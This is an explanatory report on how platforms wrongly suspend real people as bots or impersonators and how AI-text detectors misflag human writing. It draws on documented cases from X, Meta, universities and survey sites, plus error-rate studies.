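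The defence works for research on large groups but does little for an individual labelled a bot. But Gallwitz and Kreil go too far when they conclude that the best estimate of bots among the German followers is zero. Finding none in 109 is compatible with several thousand among the 270,000 flagged accounts. They did not examine the accounts that Botometer had rated as human, and their own tests showed that these ratings missed many real bots. They also knew that every account they judged had a high score, and had been publicly sceptical about bot research for years, so a blind check by someone else would have been more convincing. Some of the 11 vanished accounts may also have been bots, although even if all of them were, 88% of the sample would still have been people.

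The 2025 French study of people who relay fake news found almost the same proportion, though in an unusually active group. About 96% of the high-scoring accounts that its team checked by hand were apparently run by people.

### What nobody outside can work out

None of this gives an error rate for X or Meta. Their detectors use device records, network addresses and links between accounts, all of which Botometer lacked, so they should be more accurate, but outsiders cannot tell by how much. Outsiders who look up a suspended account usually find an empty page and no way to contact its owner. The companies' figures on restored accounts leave out people who gave up, never saw the notice or opened a new account. Nobody knows whether these people outnumber those who got their accounts back by two to one or by fifty to one.

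X and Meta test new automated rules for mistakes, but their reports don't give the results for fake accounts or spam. Before a rule goes live, X has people review a sample of the accounts or posts it would catch. Meta first runs a new rule without enforcing it, records what it would have done, and has reviewers check the results. Both tests estimate the rule's precision, meaning the share of its flags that are correct, but the reviewers' own errors affect the estimate. The estimates also describe a rule only at launch. To find the share of real people flagged over a year, a company would also have to follow a random sample of accounts it had independently confirmed as belonging to people and count how many it locked.

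## What has happened to people whose accounts were taken down as fake or automated?

No platform publishes the share of real people it locks out, so individual cases are the best evidence of what a wrong flag does to someone. They cannot show how often wrong flags happen, and most rely only on the account of the person who was locked out. The strongest cases involve X, which cited spam and bots as its reason and once admitted a mistake.

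### X's faulty spam filter, March 2026

Around 12 March 2026, people in several countries complained that X had suspended them for "inauthentic behaviors". PiunikaWeb collected their posts. Some of these users had private accounts, hardly ever posted, and mostly saved, liked and reposted other people's posts. In its automated messages, X accused users of things like "aggressive and random repost and/or liking" or "indiscriminate following", without identifying any particular repost or follow. Some users said X had rejected their appeals within seconds. Others got an email saying their account had been restored, but found it was still suspended when they tried to log in. Japanese users called the episode the "spring BAN wave", and it reached X's trending topics, according to Roboin's *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026* (2026).

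By 14 March Nikita Bier had explained that a bug in a new spam filter had misclassified some accounts for about 12 hours, and that X had restored 99% of them. Most of those people therefore lost their accounts only briefly.

The bug can't explain every complaint, though. One user said that X had suspended an account with 249,000 followers more than four months earlier, long before the faulty filter. If the 99% covers only accounts caught in those 12 hours, it leaves out anyone X wrongly suspended the week before, even if the mistake was the same kind.

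Roboin also warns suspended users against opening a new account while they wait, because X treats that as evading the suspension and may suspend related accounts too. Someone suspended by mistake who opens a new account to tell their followers what happened can therefore give X grounds to suspend them under its rules.

In June, more complaints came from users of Brave, a privacy-focused browser. They reported "inauthentic behavior" flags, restricted accounts, and broken login and verification pages. PiunikaWeb suggests that X may misread the signals such browsers send. This would fit what engineers have published about device records, but it is only a theory.

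Pinterest apologised for "over-enforcement" that had deactivated many accounts, blamed an internal error and began restoring the accounts, according to Weatherbed's *Pinterest says mass account bans were caused by an 'internal error'*. "Over-enforcement" could cover any of the site's rules, so the episode is evidence about mistaken suspensions in general and not about bot detection.

### Private accounts in the April purge

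In April X stepped up its removal of bots, and real people lost second accounts they had kept private. WIRED's *X's Big Bot Purge* describes several. Justin Diego, who covers celebrity news for 617,000 followers on YouTube and Instagram, had set up an anonymous X account in 2024 to keep track of performers on OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for pornography. He liked and bookmarked videos but never posted. One weekend he logged in and found that X had suspended the account. Tom Zohar, an actor in San Diego, said he had broken no rule and compared the loss of his collection to the burning of the library of Alexandria. The WIRED reporter had kept a similar account since 2021 and lost it the same weekend.

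These people lost archives they had spent years building. They had written little or nothing of their own on the accounts, but they had chosen and saved other people's posts, and the record of those choices was probably stored only on X.

WIRED thinks X's systems mistook quiet accounts that only like and repost for the kind spammers run to inflate engagement. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because X did not answer the magazine's questions. Diego said people sometimes need a page for things they would rather not share, and that this "doesn't make you a bot."

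Appealing is awkward for someone like Diego, who opened his account so that nobody could connect it with him, because the usual challenges ask for a phone number, an identity document or an image of the person's face. Some owners may have preferred to lose their accounts rather than identify themselves. WIRED did not report that any accounts were restored.

MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) reported that in October X began requiring flagged accounts to pass a test designed to show that the user is a real person. Such a test might have saved Diego's account, provided it didn't require him to reveal his identity.

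In the spring, Meta removed fake and inactive accounts, as well as those of users it judged to be under age. OECD's *Meta's AI-Driven Account Purge Causes Mass Suspensions and Follower Losses* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, lists ordinary users and the celebrities Lee Yufen and Sunny Wang among those affected in Taiwan. The entry is weak evidence because AI wrote its summary, which doesn't separate people who lost their accounts from people who lost followers. Someone who lost followers because Meta deleted fake accounts was not wrongly flagged.

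### The other Mark Zuckerberg

Some accounts are taken down as fake because of suspected impersonation, not automation. The best-documented case is that of Mark S. Zuckerberg, a bankruptcy lawyer in Indiana. Facebook refused him an account in about 2009 because of his name, and he had to send copies of his driving licence and birth certificate. In 2011 it removed his personal page because it thought he was lying about his name, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook reportedly disables account of attorney Mark S. Zuckerberg* (2011).

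Mark Zuckerberg, an Indiana lawyer who shares his name with Meta's chief executive, sued the company in September 2025. *An Indiana lawyer named Mark Zuckerberg is suing Meta* (Rogelberg, 2025) summarises his complaint, which says Meta disabled his business account five times and his personal account four times in eight years. Each time, the complaint says, Meta accused him of "impersonating a celebrity" and of not using an "authentic name", and he had to scan his driving licence and a credit card and send videos of his face. Meta sometimes took four to six months to restore his access. Storyboard18 reports that Facebook also suspended the page of his sister's homeowners' association for alleged impersonation.

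Zuckerberg had also paid about $11,000 to advertise his law firm on Facebook, and he says Meta kept the money while his pages were down and his competitors were still looking for clients there. Keeping it would be consistent with how Meta treats real offenders. In 2022 the company confirmed to Wired that it does not refund advertising payments when it removes a network for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, a policy that would be harsh on a customer removed by mistake.

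Indiana lawyer Mark Zuckerberg's claims against Meta include breach of contract and negligence, and he also asked for an injunction, a court order that would bind Meta in future, according to NewsNation's *Indiana lawyer Mark Zuckerberg to sue Facebook*. Meta reinstated his account and told the news site Axios that it "had been disabled in error". The outcome of the lawsuit is unclear.

The name is probably an excellent signal of impersonation, because nearly everyone else who signs up to Facebook as Mark Zuckerberg must be joking or running a scam. A rule built on it could have very high precision and still be wrong about this man every time. Facebook first saw his documents in about 2009 and has checked them again after repeated suspensions. It kept suspending him, which suggests that the outcome of each review never reached the system, or the reviewers, that flagged him next.

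### Meta's bans for fraud and child exploitation

Meta gave reasons unrelated to bots for most of the suspensions that reached the press in 2025 and 2026. The people affected went through the same kind of suspension and appeal as people whose accounts Meta takes for fake, so their cases are good evidence of how losing an account affects people, though not evidence that Meta's bot detection is bad.

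The New York Times reported several such cases on 21 July 2026, including that of Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. The business's Facebook and Instagram accounts had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta notified her that it had marked the accounts for deletion for breaking its rules on fraud and deception. Her husband said it was as if someone had shut their shop overnight. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused, writing, "You cannot request another review of this decision," according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026).

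Notebookcheck's *Instagram* points out that Meta never told Hanson which post was the problem. A business like the Hansons' may have published thousands of posts and advertisements, any of which an automated system might have flagged as a scam, so she could only deny the charge in general terms. Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told the Times that the company's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about, and that its newer AI makes fewer mistakes. His answer did not tell Hanson what she had supposedly done.

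Talon Doak also lost income, on a smaller scale. Doak, a DJ and producer in Calgary, had about 10,000 followers on Instagram and used the account to find work. He called it the modern version of a résumé. Instagram disabled the account in April 2025 under its rules on child sexual exploitation and nudity. He appealed at once, and Instagram told him to expect an answer in a day or two. About 130 days later he had heard nothing, CTV News reported. He spent the summer, his busiest season, unable to show his festival sets to anyone who might book him for the next one.

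Instagram permanently shut the personal account of Jesse Vetterl, a paramedic in the nearby town of Cochrane, that August under the same rules. He told CTV News that he minded the accusation, "something so harsh and devastating", more than losing social media. He said such errors damage people's reputations, although the broadcaster didn't report that anyone at his work had learned of the flag. But a man in his job can hardly ask colleagues or patients to back up his appeal without telling them what Meta has accused him of. By contrast, someone whom X mistakes for a bot can complain in public and risks ridicule at worst.

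It also seems easy to be flagged by accident for breaking child-safety rules. Charles Fossett-Lee, who owns a gym in Santa Barbara that runs gymnastics classes for children and so has good reason to post pictures of them exercising, says Meta removed him although he had done nothing wrong. At about that time, Meta announced that it had taken down 600,000 accounts linked to predatory behaviour towards children, and TechRound lists him among the people who say they were wrongly included. In the Spokesman-Recorder's *When Meta Deletes You* (2026), a journalist who writes about politics and culture describes the shock of losing Instagram and Threads over a post that supposedly broke the rules on depicting children.

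Athenia Rodney's case is different because hackers had taken over her accounts. Rodney has run JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States, for 17 years. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted such material, which is unclear, the system correctly flagged the accounts, but Rodney was not responsible for the violation.

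Athenia Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. According to The Next Web, none of this worked until the Times stepped in. Identity documents were an odd thing to rely on, since nobody seems to have doubted who she was. She needed to show that somebody else was logged in when the offence took place, and Meta holds those login records.

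### Memories, contacts and linked services

On 24 September 2026, Meta deleted the Facebook account that Jasmine Ault of Toronto had kept for 20 years, her Instagram account from 2011, and an Instagram account for her dog. The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won’t let her talk to a human* (2026) mentions no rule she supposedly broke, so nobody outside Meta can tell whether the company took her for a fake, a criminal or something else. She could reach only AI chatbots, which did not solve the problem. According to the headline of TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’*, the AI closed her case without letting her appeal.

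Ault did not use these accounts for business, and she described losing them as isolating. She could not look at her old posts or see what friends were doing, and she had no way to tell people that she hadn't blocked them and wasn't ignoring them. A friend who doesn't know about a ban may well take the account's disappearance as a snub, and someone with 20 years of contacts on one site may have no other way to reach them.

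Richard Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Calgary, advises people never to store their pictures and videos with only one social media company. This is sensible, but a backup would have saved only Ault's photographs and the Hansons' lessons, not the friends and million followers they lost with their accounts.

People can also lose several accounts at once. Fossett-Lee lost his gym's Facebook and Instagram pages along with his personal account. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1219*, users report that a flag for child exploitation content locked them out of Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer whom Meta has banned three times, described being suddenly locked out of WhatsApp without warning or explanation. In much of Europe people arrange work and childcare on WhatsApp, so a decision about an Instagram photo can stop a parent from reading messages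 from their child's nursery.

A lockout can also affect other people. Laetitia Van Ruymbeke, also of Toronto, lost access to Instagram in the summer of 2026 and does not know why. Her mother, Chantal Fry, tried to help her get back on and was apparently locked out too, according to *This Toronto woman was kicked off Instagram and she doesn’t know why* (Foran, 2026). If so, Meta's systems may have linked the two accounts through a shared phone or network address. Zuckerberg's sister may have had a similar problem, or Facebook may simply have seen the surname on her page.

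### How the cases ended

People got their accounts back fastest when the company found the fault itself. X reversed the March suspensions in bulk, apparently without waiting for each owner to win an appeal. A company can only do this when a mistake affects enough people at once for somebody to notice. Zuckerberg's problem was almost unique to him, so it would not have shown up on any graph at Meta.

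Publicity helped individual users more than the appeal form did. The Canadian Press says Meta restored some of the accounts in the Times report after the newspaper asked about them, though it is unclear whether the Hansons' were among them. According to TechRound, Meta had also restored several users' accounts in 2025 after the BBC raised their cases. Google restored Noah Dunnagan's account less than a day after his post spread.

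News reports exaggerate how often publicity gets an account restored. A reporter who writes about a suspension normally asks the company for comment, which puts the case in front of staff who can fix it. People who got their accounts back through the ordinary form after a day, or who quietly gave up, don't make the news. Meta restored half a million EU accounts in the first half of 2025, and very few of their owners can have had a journalist's help.

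Ordinary appeals sometimes succeed, as one did for the X user quoted in Search Engine Journal. On a Reddit forum where suspended X users trade advice, PiunikaWeb found people who had succeeded on their second attempt and several who had succeeded on about their fifth, some after X had told them it could not restore the account. One user had sent 23 appeals and was still waiting.

The site concludes that persistence and a polite, well-structured email make appeals succeed. That may be true, but people whose polite emails failed have less reason to post them as examples. Several users also recommend waiting 48 hours between appeals, which puts the fifth more than a week after the first. Perhaps the extra appeals did nothing and X took a week or two to review the case.

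Some people who got their accounts back were banned again. Meta restored one influencer's account, banned him again days later for copyright, and then reinstated him once more. The technology site Slashdot summarises an August 2025 BBC report on an Instagram user whose ban a human moderator is said to have reviewed and upheld in June. Instagram restored his account at the end of July and apologised for the mistake. Hours after the BBC asked Meta's press office about him, Instagram banned him again and Facebook banned him for the first time. He got his Facebook account back two days later but was still locked out of Instagram. None of the banned users in the BBC's examples learned which post had broken a rule.

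Others were still locked out when their stories were published. By then, Ault had been locked out for five days and Doak for more than four months. Newspapers seldom follow up on such cases, so some of these people have probably recovered their accounts since.

CTRL+Z, a nonprofit that tries to hold technology companies to account, has counted 154 complaints since 2025 from journalists and news outlets over suspended or blocked accounts, 57 of them in 2026, according to LatAm Journalism Review. The total is preliminary, and people who complain to the group are likely to be those whose appeals failed. Luã Cruz, its litigation director, says that Meta sometimes never restores an account and cites technical difficulties, even when a court has ordered it to. Cruz is Meta's opponent in these disputes, but if an account's data is already gone, an owner who wins may have nothing to recover.

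## What happens when a person's own writing or art is taken for AI output?

In a dispute over an essay or a picture, unlike a lockout, the accused can argue with a person and both sides can look at the work. Such disputes are often still no easier to settle, because the accuser has a score from an AI detector or a strong hunch, and the accused has only their word and any drafts they kept.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

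Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Software can therefore run through a finished essay and record how probable the model rated each word the writer used. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of words, p₁ is the probability of the first word, p₂ is that of the second word given the first, and so on. If the model gives every word a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity is 10. Chatbots favour probable words, so low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the text. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the detector GPTZero relies on perplexity and on "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies across the text.

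Other detectors, such as Originality.ai and Pangram, are classifiers like the ones that score accounts, except that they learn from texts labelled as human or AI. Pangram's makers also look for human texts that the program misclassifies and retrain it on those. According to the appendix to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram splits a text into segments, scores each one, and then gives the whole text a label such as human, mixed or AI.

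Both kinds produce a score, and as with accounts, somebody has to choose a threshold. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, write the two possible errors like this, where s is the score and τ the threshold:

false positive rate = P(s ≥ τ | a person wrote the text)

false negative rate = P(s < τ | AI wrote the text)

Raising the detection threshold τ reduces the number of human writers wrongly flagged but lets more AI text through. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide what false positive rate it can accept, which they call a policy cap, and then set τ to meet it. They advise a strict cap for education. At a cap of 0.5%, Pangram was the only one of the four detectors they tested that still caught AI text reliably.

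### How often current detectors flag human writing

Writing from before chatbots is the best test for false flags, because any AI flag on it is almost certainly a mistake. Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, novels and résumés. Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages of about 500 words, published before 2022 by 99 well-known writers. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 abstracts of research papers from 2013 to 2015. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) covers essays that applicants to an American master's programme in public policy submitted between 2020 and 2022, with the last deadline a day after ChatGPT came out.

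| Human texts | What counts as a flag | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,992 passages from before 2020 | Threshold tuned to each genre | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
| 495 passages from before 2022 | The detector's own "AI" verdict | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| 306 abstracts, 2013–15 | Score of 0.5 or more | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Admissions essays, 2020–22 | "AI" label (for GPTZero, only at high confidence) | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | Not tested |
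| The same essays | "AI" or "mixed" label, at any confidence | 1.4–2.8% | 1.0–1.6% | Not tested |

The ranges cover different genres or years. On this evidence, the best detectors rarely flag human writing. In a small test in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged all 200 AI texts and none of the 200 human ones. Some of detectors' bad reputation comes from older software. RoBERTa, an open-source detector trained on the output of the early model GPT-2, flagged 31% to 78% of the human passages in Jabarian and Imas's test, depending on genre.

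People are not obviously better. In the admissions study, five admissions officers judged by eye whether AI had written a set of essays. Most could sometimes tell the difference, but one gave nearly every essay the same rating.

The true error rate could still be about 0.6% despite no mistakes in 495 passages, or somewhat higher because each author supplied five of them. The passages came from well-known writers rather than typical students, and some may have been in the detectors' training data. None of the tests included Turnitin, the detector used in most of the student cases below. Even at an error rate of 0.1%, a university that checks 100,000 honest essays a year would flag about 100, and the share of its flags that were wrong would depend on how common cheating was.

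Treating a "mixed" label as proof of cheating raises the error rate roughly tenfold. The risk also adds up, because each applicant wrote at least five essays. In 2022 Pangram labeled at least one essay "AI" or "mixed" for 11.9% of applicants. If its mistakes had fallen at random, a 2.8% error rate on each of five essays would have affected about 13% of applicants, so the errors seem to have been spread across many people rather than concentrated on a few. A few of the flagged applicants may have used an early AI tool, which would make the true error rate lower.

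Extra material in the file can also affect the label. When the researchers removed formatting marks, headers and the essay question, 1,015 essays (2.7%) changed label, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. A teacher who uploads an essay with the assignment question still at the top may get a flag that the student's own words would not have triggered.

### Short, formal and edited text

Short text gives a detector less evidence. In Jabarian and Imas's test, GPTZero flagged 2.4% of human Amazon reviews, which averaged 80 words, and 0.5% of excerpts from novels, which averaged nearly 1,000. Originality.ai often returned no score for very short texts, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*.

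Formal writing uses stock phrases and standard vocabulary, which makes it easier for a model to predict. Karr and colleagues found that long words and academic vocabulary correlated with higher scores, at about 0.3. Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025 but only 2% of chemistry ones, which Karr and colleagues take as a sign that detectors treat disciplines unevenly. AI assistance is a likelier explanation for most of the recent flags, because Pangram flagged no theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, when theologians were presumably also writing formally. Nobody has checked this with the people who wrote the abstracts.

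AI-edited text is the hardest case. Karr and colleagues asked an AI model to improve the prose of real abstracts. Pangram then flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The researchers describe these as light edits, but their prompt asked for a rewrite that sounded more human, which goes well beyond correcting punctuation. Whether such a flag is a false positive depends on the rules the writer was under. If a university allows AI polishing, the detector has correctly identified AI use, but the writer has broken no rule.

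Karr and colleagues also ran the AI-written versions through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detectors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of the results. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still worked well against a different humanizer, so the result may depend on the tool and the year. If the newer finding is typical, a student who openly polishes an essay is more likely to be flagged than one who runs a wholly AI-written essay through a humanizer.

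### Why a score cannot prove authorship

An AI detector's score describes a text's wording and doesn't show who supplied the ideas or whether the writer was allowed to use AI. UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) makes this point about Turnitin's figures, noting that a high score may reflect AI use that the student declared.

An AI detector's result is also very hard to rebut. A plagiarism report gives the matching source, which the student can look up and dispute, but a detector gives a percentage and at most some highlighted sentences. Running the essay through a second detector may only add confusion. In the newspaper study, Pangram and GPTZero disagreed on 118 of the 1,000 articles run through both, and only Pangram flagged 108 of those. Vendors can also update a detector without notice, so repeating the check months later may give a different score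 for the same text.

In *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, Mikros (2025) explains that American federal judges ask whether an expert's method is testable, has a known error rate and follows agreed standards. He doubts that AI detection meets that test yet, partly because of its errors on the work of non-native writers. University panels can generally admit a detector's score without asking these questions.

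### Students

Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, handed in a history essay in November 2024 after getting help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%. His professor gave it a zero and reported him. Newby denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which both gave a 0% chance of AI writing.

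According to the ruling in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), Adelphi's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. The professor then wrote to Newby that he had expected the office to reach its own decision, but "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Newby appealed, and the officer who had issued the finding rejected the appeal two days later.

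On 28 January 2026 Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding against Newby and ordered Adelphi to clear his record. The professor's email had undermined the accusation, and Adelphi had denied Newby an adviser of his choice, ignored the other detector results and let one official hear an appeal against his own decision. Overturning the penalty, which was one workshop, had taken 14 months and a lawsuit. "It feels incredible to finally have my name cleared," Newby told Newsday.

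New York courts ask only whether a private university acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules, so the judge did not decide whether Newby had used AI or whether Turnitin works. The parents' detector results were weak evidence for the same reasons as Turnitin's, and the judge would probably have upheld Adelphi's decision if the university had considered those results and explained why it disagreed.

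The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, after a full hearing over an exam that several graders thought AI had written. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that Yang submitted a 35-page denial, had an advocate and cross-examined witnesses. The panel decided that he had more likely than not used AI, based on irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony rather than detector evidence. The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026. Yang still denies using AI, and the ruling adds no finding on that question beyond the panel's judgement.

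One of Yang's graders had put the exam questions to an AI program and noticed that its answers were comparable to Yang's. This is poor evidence by itself, because competent answers to the same question tend to resemble one another. A student suing the University of Michigan says her instructor went further, giving an AI her own outline and treating the similar result as proof that she had used AI. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) lists her case as pending, along with one against Yale and one against a California school district. According to GradPilot, which sells help with essays and so has an interest in the subject, no American court has yet ruled against a detector itself, and students who win do so because the process was unfair.

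Students in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) without suing, once their university's own procedures are finished. Under the OIA's *Casework note*, the university must prove misconduct on the balance of probability. The university should share its evidence in advance, including any detector report, invite the student to supply notes and drafts, and give reasons.

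OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) summarises cases in which several universities did not do this. One relied entirely on a viva, an oral exam about the work, held so long after the deadline that the student said they had forgotten some of it. The university had shared none of its evidence beforehand. In another case, a panel recorded that a student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed that the student had talked about looking up synonyms on Google. OIA partly upheld that complaint, though it agreed with the university that the student had received too much help from another person.

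An autistic student had the clearest vindication. The university's detector had already flagged one of the student's earlier essays, which the university later accepted as the student's own work. The student supplied planning notes for the new essay, but the panel did not properly consider them. It also compared the essay with other work without letting the student comment on all of it. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

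Turnitin flagged one postgraduate's essay, which also cited sources that did not exist. Invented sources are common in AI writing and are better evidence than a detection score. The student said they had muddled their references, and produced the real sources and earlier versions of the essay. After the OIA raised concerns, the university admitted that its decision lacked detail and agreed to reconsider it. Some accusations are correct. The OIA rejected a complaint from a student who had used AI on their dissertation without declaring it, and had told the examiners at a viva that they used it.

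The OIA asks a university to reconsider its decision and does not rule on whether the student used AI. It says it found for the student in some way in 20% of the complaints it closed in 2025, but that figure covers all complaints, few of which concern AI.

Helpful evidence mostly shows the work in progress. William Quarterman, a student at the University of California, Davis, cleared himself in 2023 with the edit history of his Google document, GradPilot reports. An edit history can show a text growing over hours or days, with false starts and deletions. A cheat could retype a chatbot's answer by hand, but faking plausible revisions takes much more effort. Questioning the student in person also works well if it happens soon and covers how they did the work as well as what it is about. Neither helps much when a student writes offline in one sitting and overwrites the file.

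Even an accusation that is later dismissed can do harm. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025). The university called the figures substantially overstated but said it had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals. One nursing student had "results withheld" on her transcript for six months while applying for graduate jobs. The university stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025.

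### Freelance writers and applicants

Freelance writers have much less protection. A client who suspects a writer of using AI can stop sending work without holding a hearing or even mentioning the suspicion. The writer may have drafts but nobody to show them to. A court might order the client to pay an outstanding invoice if the contract supports the claim, but it will not make the client commission another article. These losses leave few records, so nobody knows how common they are.

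How often human writing is wrongly flagged depends heavily on the detector. In Epoch AI's test, 16 of Originality.ai's 19 mistakes were on fiction, where it flagged about one human passage in ten. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also found that Originality.ai leaned towards calling human text AI. An editor who rejected every short story it flagged would turn away many honest writers.

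Suspicion can harm a writer even without a detector or an accusation. In the admissions experiment, officers gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers controlled for the essays' measured quality and whether GPTZero had classified them as AI. The experiment was small, with five officers and 100 essays, but an applicant who lost a place this way would never know there was anything to appeal.

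### Paid survey participants

Researchers worry, with reason, both about bots filling in questionnaires and about people pasting in answers from a chatbot, so a survey participant can be wrongly suspected of either. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran surveys with 250 participants and found AI-assisted answers from under 10% of those on the recruitment site Prolific and over 80% of those on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

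Prolific sells researchers two checks. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* describes the first, launched in May 2025, which looks at more than 15 behaviours, such as copying and pasting or switching browser tabs. The second, from February 2026, looks for bots. An honest participant might switch tabs to answer a message or look up a word, and has no drafts to prove that the answers are their own.

Prolific says that 98.7% of its flags are correct and that its false positive rate is 0.6%. Its *Methodological justification pack* adds that the system catches 78.9% of AI-assisted answers and classifies 88.4% of all answers correctly. Those figures are consistent only if about half the answers in the test were AI-assisted, and they imply a false positive rate nearer 1.1%. On the real site, where a much smaller share of answers is AI-assisted, something like one flag in ten would be wrong. Sean Westwood,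 a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify Prolific's claims because it has not given them access to the checker.

On Prolific, the researcher who ran the survey decides whether to reject a flagged answer. Prolific tells participants in *What are authenticity checks?* to message the researcher politely, ask for a review and then use the company's dispute process. The company that sold the check therefore also reviews the dispute. Its support staff cannot lift the temporary restriction on taking further studies, even if the participant believes the flag was a mistake.

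Researchers on Prolific cannot reject a participant solely for being caught by a trap the researchers set for AI, such as a hidden instruction, according to Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that researchers routinely approve AI-assisted work, so they may be too lenient more often than too strict.

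### Artists

On 27 December 2022 Ben Moran, a digital illustrator in Vietnam, posted *A Muse in Warzone* to r/Art, a Reddit forum with 22 million members that bans AI art. Moderators removed the picture and banned Moran. Artnet News reported that Moran had made it in Photoshop as a commission for a book cover.

A volunteer moderator judged the picture by eye, without using a detector. Moran appealed by message and offered to send the Photoshop file, which would have shown how the image was built up. According to Futurism, the moderator replied, "I don't believe you," and said that "it's so obviously an AI prompted design that it doesn't matter" whether Moran had painted it. Hyperallergic's *Artist Banned From Subreddit Over Work Resembling AI Art* reported that the moderator also told Moran to "find a different style".

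A layered Photoshop file is about the best evidence an artist can offer for a digital painting, and it is stronger than what most students can offer for an essay. It didn't help Moran because the moderator was by then judging the picture by how it looked rather than by who made it, and no file could change that. Moran posted the exchange on Twitter, and the dispute grew until the moderators locked down the forum, according to VICE's *I Don't Believe You*. Reddit leaves most such decisions to each forum's volunteers, so an artist in Moran's position had no independent body to appeal to.

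## Who is flagged most often?

A false positive rate is an average over everyone a system checks, so it can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 4.1% of people in one tenth of its user base and 0.1% of everyone else. Its overall rate is only 0.5%, but about four-fifths of the people it wrongly flags are in the smaller group.

Detectors react to plain wording, a busy network address or an odd browser, which are more common in some groups than others. They rarely have data on whether someone is foreign, disabled or poor.

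### Non-native writers

The belief that AI detectors are unfair to foreign students comes largely from one 2023 study. Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English proficiency exam, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays.

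Liang attributed the false flags to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. Writers with a small English vocabulary use common words, as chatbots do, which makes their text easier to predict. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which contains the study, reports that the 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the others. In early 2023, detectors wrongly flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT make the word choices sound more native, and flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them.

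Chinese exam candidates and American 13-year-olds differ in age, schooling and task as well as first language, which weakens the comparison. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, suggests that part of such a gap may come from the conditions under which a group usually writes. If tightly prescribed writing looks more like a machine's, detectors will give exam essays high AI scores whoever wrote them. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also notes that Liang's sample was small, and cites later research in which carefully built detectors were not biased.

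Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran Liang's essays through Plagramme, a current commercial detector. It wrongly flagged 21 of the TOEFL essays (23%) and none of the American ones, a difference too large to be chance. In 2023, even the best of the seven detectors flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays. The improvement may be overstated, since Liang's essays have been available to other researchers for years and a company could have trained on them. Perplexity doesn't explain the remaining gap, because Plagramme's scores for these essays were almost unrelated to it. Al Ali and colleagues did not identify the cause.

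Their main experiment was in Czech, where the gap disappeared. Plagramme wrongly flagged 2% of essays by learners of Czech and 1% of essays by Czech schoolchildren, too small a difference to be meaningful with about 100 essays in each group. A limited vocabulary makes a learner's text easier to predict, but grammatical mistakes make it harder, and Czech gives learners many more chances to get a word ending wrong. Learners may therefore look more like machines as their grammar improves, and the most proficient learners did write more predictable Czech than the others.

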